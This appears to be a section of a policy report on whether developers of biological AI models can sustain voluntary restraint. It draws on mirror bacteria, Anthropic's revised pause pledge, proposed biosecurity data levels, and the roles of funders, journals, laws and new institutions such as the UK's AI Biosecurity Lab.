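Since December 2024, scientists have been trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported a warning by 38 researchers that such an organism could evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked.

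Colleagues have more reason to believe a warning from someone who gives up their own project than from someone who never wanted to pursue it. Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had wanted to build a mirror cell, and in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they describe starting work towards one around 2018.

There is no public sign that anyone has since set out to make a mirror bacterium. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that this case is easier than nuclear weapons were because nobody has made such an organism and it is probably at least ten years away. Mirror bacteria also seem to offer few benefits, and leading scientists in several countries, including China, agree about the risk. In the two-player payoffs, a player who goes ahead alone gains little and is exposed to the harm along with everyone else, so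 restraint is attractive even without a threat of retaliation.

The limit also doesn't restrict most related research. Chemists already make individual mirror-image molecules, which might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the warning was about whole organisms that can reproduce. A narrow limit restricts fewer people, so fewer have a reason to break it. As the chemistry improves, it will get harder to separate useful chemistry from steps towards a living cell.

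However, the restraint on building mirror cells has hardly been tested. It has lasted less than two years, and nobody could have broken it in that time, because BBC Science Focus reports that technical obstacles still make a mirror cell impossible. It also quotes a March 2026 finding by the United Nations' scientific advisory board that laboratories have already built some of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material, and that further progress could let more people attempt the rest. In the tipping example, that would add entrants, some of whom might disagree about the danger.

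Developers of biological models have already missed the easiest time to agree on restraint for today's models, which hundreds of groups build and which benefit medicine. They could still agree on restraint for a kind of model that nobody has released, such as a much more capable genome model trained on human viruses. Agreement would be easiest before any laboratory had spent years working on one.

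### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic, which develops general-purpose AI, withdrew a promise to pause development and said that competition was the reason. It had made the promise in a policy published in September 2023, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Under that policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, regardless of what other companies did.

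A new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It attributes the change to "a collective action problem": if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, those others would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

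This is the replacement argument, applied to a whole company instead of one model. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. It withdrew its promise because it expected others not to pause, and in an assurance game that expectation is enough to end restraint. This reasoning is also convenient for a company that would have lost a great deal by pausing, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the change was due to the collective-action problem.

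Other parts of the old policy did spread. In a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies added filters to block help with biological weapons, as Anthropic had. Anthropic had been able to put these safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but doubted it could do the same with the stronger measures that more dangerous models would need. So rivals copied measures that a company could afford by itself, while Anthropic dropped the promise that had no upper limit on its cost.

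Uncertainty about the danger also contributed. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But once its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, and the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and newer models had replaced the ones under study before the studies finished. In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, people cooperate according to the risk they perceive, so ambiguous test results would make cooperation less likely even if the true risk were high.

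The new policy includes some promises that depend on rivals. If Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match them, delaying if necessary. The second promise has a tipping point of 100%, because a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. If every company adopted the same condition, they could all end up careful or all end up waiting for someone else to start. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions apply.

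Anthropic could still pause after withdrawing the promise, and by July 2026 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that it would strongly consider doing so in other circumstances too. But a rival deciding whether to hold back can rely less on a statement that a company will consider pausing than on a promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi accuses the company of replacing hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to itself, though he thinks it better to say so openly than to break a promise quietly. The episode probably makes all developers' unconditional pledges a little less believable, including those of biological developers who face no such competition.

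### How the conditions fared

| Condition for restraint to last | Case | What the case suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Enough others restrain | AlphaFold 3's non-commercial terms | Supports it: two of three imitators dropped the condition after one free rival appeared |
| Few developers can break the limit | H5N1 pause | Supports it: 39 signatories were enough for a year |
| Restraint is cheap | Anthropic's policy | Supports it: rivals copied the affordable safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew the open-ended promise |
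| Developers agree about the danger | Mirror bacteria | Supports it so far, but nobody could have built one yet |
| Developers agree about the danger | H5N1 pause | Counts partly against it: scientists who defended the research still stopped for a year |
| Developers expect to meet again | H5N1 pause | Fits it, though fear of government rules may explain the pause as well |
| Others can see a breach | Biodesign commitments | Leaves it open: nobody seems to have checked whether signatories comply |
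| Breaking a promise brings a penalty | H5N1 pause | Counts against needing a formal penalty, at least in a small field that depends on journals |

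## Can restraint work without every developer's consent?

A letter with 39 signatures was enough to pause research on H5N1 for a year. Nobody could gather signatures from every group able to build a biological model, but those groups depend on a much smaller number of shared data archives, base models, journals and funders. If an archive, base-model provider, journal or funder sets a condition, that condition also applies to developers who would never have signed a pledge.

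### Fewer people to persuade

Suppose twenty developers could build a dangerous model, but all of them need a dataset that only two laboratories hold. As long as both laboratories keep the dataset private, none of the developers can build the model, however careless they are. Safety is still a weakest-link good, but it now depends on the less careful of the two laboratories.

This also weakens the unilateralist's curse. With the same random errors as before and a release whose true value is −1, at least one of twenty developers publishes by mistake 97% of the time. If the two laboratories decide instead, the chance of a mistaken release is 29%. It drops to 2.5% if each laboratory holds a different half of the data and developers need both halves, because both laboratories would then have to make the same mistake. Safety then depends on the more careful laboratory, as in a best-shot good,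 although one over-cautious laboratory could also block useful work.

Developers also have less to fear from each other, because rivals who also lack the data can't use it to win users by being less careful. The laboratories that hold the data still lose the citations a public dataset would have brought them. The collective-action problem therefore remains, but it involves fewer people, and a funder could more easily compensate them.

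Rivals may eventually find a way around the missing data, but the delay can be long. Suppose twenty rivals would each release a model at a rate of 0.2 a year, and having to generate their own data cut that rate to 0.02. The average wait until the first release would rise from three months to two and a half years, the same as if eighteen of the twenty had agreed to hold back.

Computing power is a poor input to control because most biological models need so little of it, but data may be a better one. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, argue that AI is increasingly accessible, while biological data remain costly to produce and require expertise. The National Academies, in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), expect biological AI tools to keep learning from large datasets.

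### Five levels of data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented the idea to a wider scientific audience in *Science* the same month. The proposal grew out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, at which more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that they had endorsed the framework itself, but the longer of the two papers says only that they supported data controls in general.

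A dataset's level depends on how much it would probably add to a model's dangerous abilities. The vast majority of biological data would be in BDL-0, with no restrictions.

| Level | What a researcher must do | Where the data are |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing | Openly available |
| BDL-1 | Register and accept monitoring | Downloadable |
| BDL-2 | Prove identity and institutional affiliation | Downloadable, with hidden marks to help trace leaks |
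| BDL-3 | Get approval for the particular use | Secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Pass screening first and let the government review the results | Secure research environment, with strict control of any resulting model |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and receive only results that somebody has checked. Health researchers already study patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England, though not to train large AI models. If the most hazardous data were kept in such an environment, a developer could train a model on it but could not take the weights out to publish them.

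The rules would cover only newly created data but apply to every scientist, including those at private companies. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the definitions, because Bloomfield and colleagues don't want scientists or the agencies that fund them to judge the risks of their own research. Researchers would classify a dataset before collecting it. They would have a guaranteed deadline for the official decision and a right to appeal.

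Controls on data could make it safer to publish models. If the data a developer excluded from training were hard to obtain, the developer could publish its model's weights with less worry that others would further train the model on that data.

Agreed data levels would help cautious developers even without a law. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the framework, told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess. With a common list, a developer could state which levels it had left out, and a rival could leave out the same ones.

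### How strong is the evidence?

The proposal relies on the claim that a model trained without certain data will lack certain abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the poor performance of ESM3 and Evo 2 on virus-related tasks, but unfiltered models did about as badly as Evo 2 in Scale AI's tests. A more convincing result comes from some of the same researchers, who compared a filtered model before and after further training on the kind of data its developer had left out. The added training improved its predictions about the excluded subject, though better predictions are still far from a working design.

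These results all concern fairly basic data. For the upper levels, the paper assumes that data closely describing a dangerous property are especially useful for teaching a model about it. It calls its levels hypotheses and acknowledges that some models already manage without the more specialised data. If large models can learn enough from huge amounts of ordinary data, restricting the specialised data would achieve little, and the paper says the levels would need revision.

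Developers could test the assumption by training otherwise identical models with and without each kind of data, and the paper calls for systematic tests of this sort. Until someone does them, the evidence for the principle is stronger than the evidence for the exact boundaries between levels.

### What data controls would miss, and what they would cost

Anyone can already download much of the relevant data, and the framework wouldn't withdraw it. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) reports that a few laboratories hold most data on the sequences and functions of pathogens, but describes the main sequence archives as mostly open. The framework can therefore only limit how much future models gain from new data, and can't prevent developers from building models about as capable as today's.

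How soon that would matter depends on how fast the data grow. As a made-up example, if the stock of relevant data doubled every three years, the rules would cover half of it after three years and about 90% after ten. But the older 10% would still be public and might be enough to train a dangerous model if training methods improved.

Scientists have reason to worry about delays. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already restricts access to human genetic data, and its committees can take months to consider a request. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are difficult or impossible to appeal. The deadlines and appeals that Bloomfield and colleagues propose are meant to avoid these problems, but a board with too few staff could still miss its deadlines.

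Outbreaks are a harder problem. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because vaccine researchers need it immediately. But the data would stay public after the outbreak ended, so the exception could release some of the information the rules were meant to protect. Applying the exception slowly would be worse in a pandemic, when a few weeks' delay could lead to many deaths.

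The cost would also fall unevenly. Secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models are expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could use. Users might still have to pay fees, which a laboratory in a poor country might struggle to afford. Its scientists would also have to prove their credentials to reviewers who had never heard of their institution. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, the notes to an interview with Pannu and Bloomfield, says that most high-level data come from the United States. That makes control easier but would leave scientists elsewhere dependent on American decisions.

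The Belfer Center recommends faster access for accredited academic, medical and public-interest researchers. This would reduce their delays, but it wouldn't help a capable scientist who can't get accredited.

A laboratory that generates its own data could still defect by publishing it illegally, and an approved user could leak a downloaded dataset. An American board would have no authority over foreign data holders. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

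### Base models and the sites that host them

Developers of popular base models have some of the same influence as data holders, since 58 models in Epoch AI's database build on a single family of protein language models. But other developers will accept a new base model's limits only if it improves enough on the old one, and even then they can try to train the missing ability back in.

Websites that host model weights could ask for a risk assessment before accepting a biological model. If the main sites refused a model, it would probably reach fewer people, but its developer could still host the files itself or find a less demanding site.

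A host has much more control if it offers managed access instead of downloads. NTI published a framework for managed access in January 2026. According to the Belfer Center, it divides biological tools into four risk levels and sets different checks for people who query a tool and people who receive the whole model.

The Belfer Center suggests that the US government could provide a central host, which would let a university group restrict access to its model without paying for servers and monitoring. That would remove a large part of the cost of restraint, but a developer that wanted to publish its weights could decline the offer.

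### Funders and journals

Funders can give developers a financial reason for restraint. A laboratory that would lose its next grant by publishing a dangerous model has less to gain from publishing first. The International Bio Funders Compact is an agreement among life-science funders to consider biosafety and biosecurity when they award money. According to the Belfer Center, the compact is voluntary and has no means of enforcement, so a developer could apply to a funder that hasn't joined.

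Government funders have more power because so many laboratories rely on them. NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA, which came out of the debate around the 1975 Asilomar conference, are still central to American biosafety policy, but they apply only to institutions that accept NIH money. Bloomfield and colleagues would let NIH write the first data rules if Congress is slow to act. They warn, however, that rules from NIH alone would leave out much of the private sector.

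The Belfer Center would extend the conditions to federal contracts, cloud credits and research partnerships, which many companies want. A company with enough private money or a laboratory with a foreign funder could still ignore the conditions.

Journals control the credit that university groups compete for. A journal could require a risk assessment with each paper about a capable biological model and accept managed access where it would normally insist on open weights. Careful groups could then show restraint and still publish. But a group can also post its paper online or, as the horsepox researchers did, find a more permissive journal. Companies that don't need academic credit have even less reason to comply.

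### A legal minimum

If a law binds every developer in a country, none of them loses users to a less careful domestic rival. The law can also bind developers in Deadlock, who would never agree to hold back. But few existing AI laws were written with biological models in mind, and most biological models are too small for the American laws to cover.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law also sets its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Training Evo 2 took about 2% of that, by the estimate in the section on foreign developers. The European Union's AI Act has no separate rules for biological models, although regulators might count some of them as general-purpose AI.

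The EU may fill part of this gap. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would create an advisory group to monitor biological AI models. The group could alert EU institutions if it suspected that a model posed a serious biological risk and pass its concerns to the officials who enforce the AI Act.

The Belfer Center recommends that American rules apply to models with dangerous biological abilities, even models that fall below the usual computing thresholds. Developers would have to test such models before release and keep records for inspection. Finding the models would be difficult, because a regulator can track a handful of frontier companies much more easily than hundreds of university groups. Requiring every group to run expensive tests would also burden the many whose tools are harmless.

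The Belfer Center proposes combining the requirements with rewards such as tax credits and some protection from lawsuits for developers that follow the rules. Developers abroad could still release what they liked, and someone in the United States could publish a model anonymously. The existing state laws may not last either. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers unduly burdensome. The Belfer Center warns that doing so without a federal replacement would remove the only mandatory AI safety rules in the United States.

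### Institutions that make restraint cheaper or easier to see

RAND is developing a Risk Index Observatory to keep its assessments of biological tools up to date. It plans to eventually search the web automatically for new tools and use a language model to help decide which ones experts should review. The public will see summaries, and trusted governments will get more detail. A government could use the observatory to notice a dangerous release early, but rival developers may learn too little from the summaries to check on each other.

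RAND is also planning a self-assessment calculator. Developers will enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, then receive a risk estimate and suggested voluntary safeguards. This could help a small laboratory that can't afford outside experts. It could also show two developers which of their assumptions differ. But an optimistic developer may enter optimistic answers, and RAND says the calculator won't serve as a safety certificate, so a good result wouldn't prove to others that a model was safe.

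In its strategy of 18 August 2026, RAND (2026) starts from the view that no single safeguard is enough. The strategy addresses attacks at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, as lead author Steph Guerra explained in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). It has nine measures:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools.
- One expands the screening of biological materials and the people who order them.
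- Three deter attacks through early warning, tracing the attacker and responding quickly to outbreaks.
- Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs.

Four of the nine measures, those for screening and deterrence, don't depend on how developers release their models. Deterrence is meant for states and other well-resourced groups that access controls may not stop, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reproduces the strategy's main findings. RAND adds that some measures will take years to build and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

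DNA synthesis screening reduces reliance on model developers because it takes place after the design stage and applies whichever model produced the design. Hindustan Times reports that leaders of several AI companies have urged the US government to make screening mandatory, but Congress has not yet passed a law.

The British government is also funding defences. On 24 October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it calls the first dedicated organisation of its kind. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, in the form of model credits, computing power, trusted access and technical support. A separate £65 million will pay for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising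 threat concerns*.

The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to develop vaccines and treatments faster. According to Hindustan Times, one of the lab's two objectives is to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but the government's announcement gives the lab no power to inspect models or restrict their developers.

The lab could still make restraint more worthwhile by helping defenders use the delay. Its scientists will also have trusted access to models that the public can't use, so restricting a model will hinder defensive research less. The Cabinet Office says the lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, but up to two thirds of its initial backing comes from two AI companies, which could make it harder for the lab to criticise their models.
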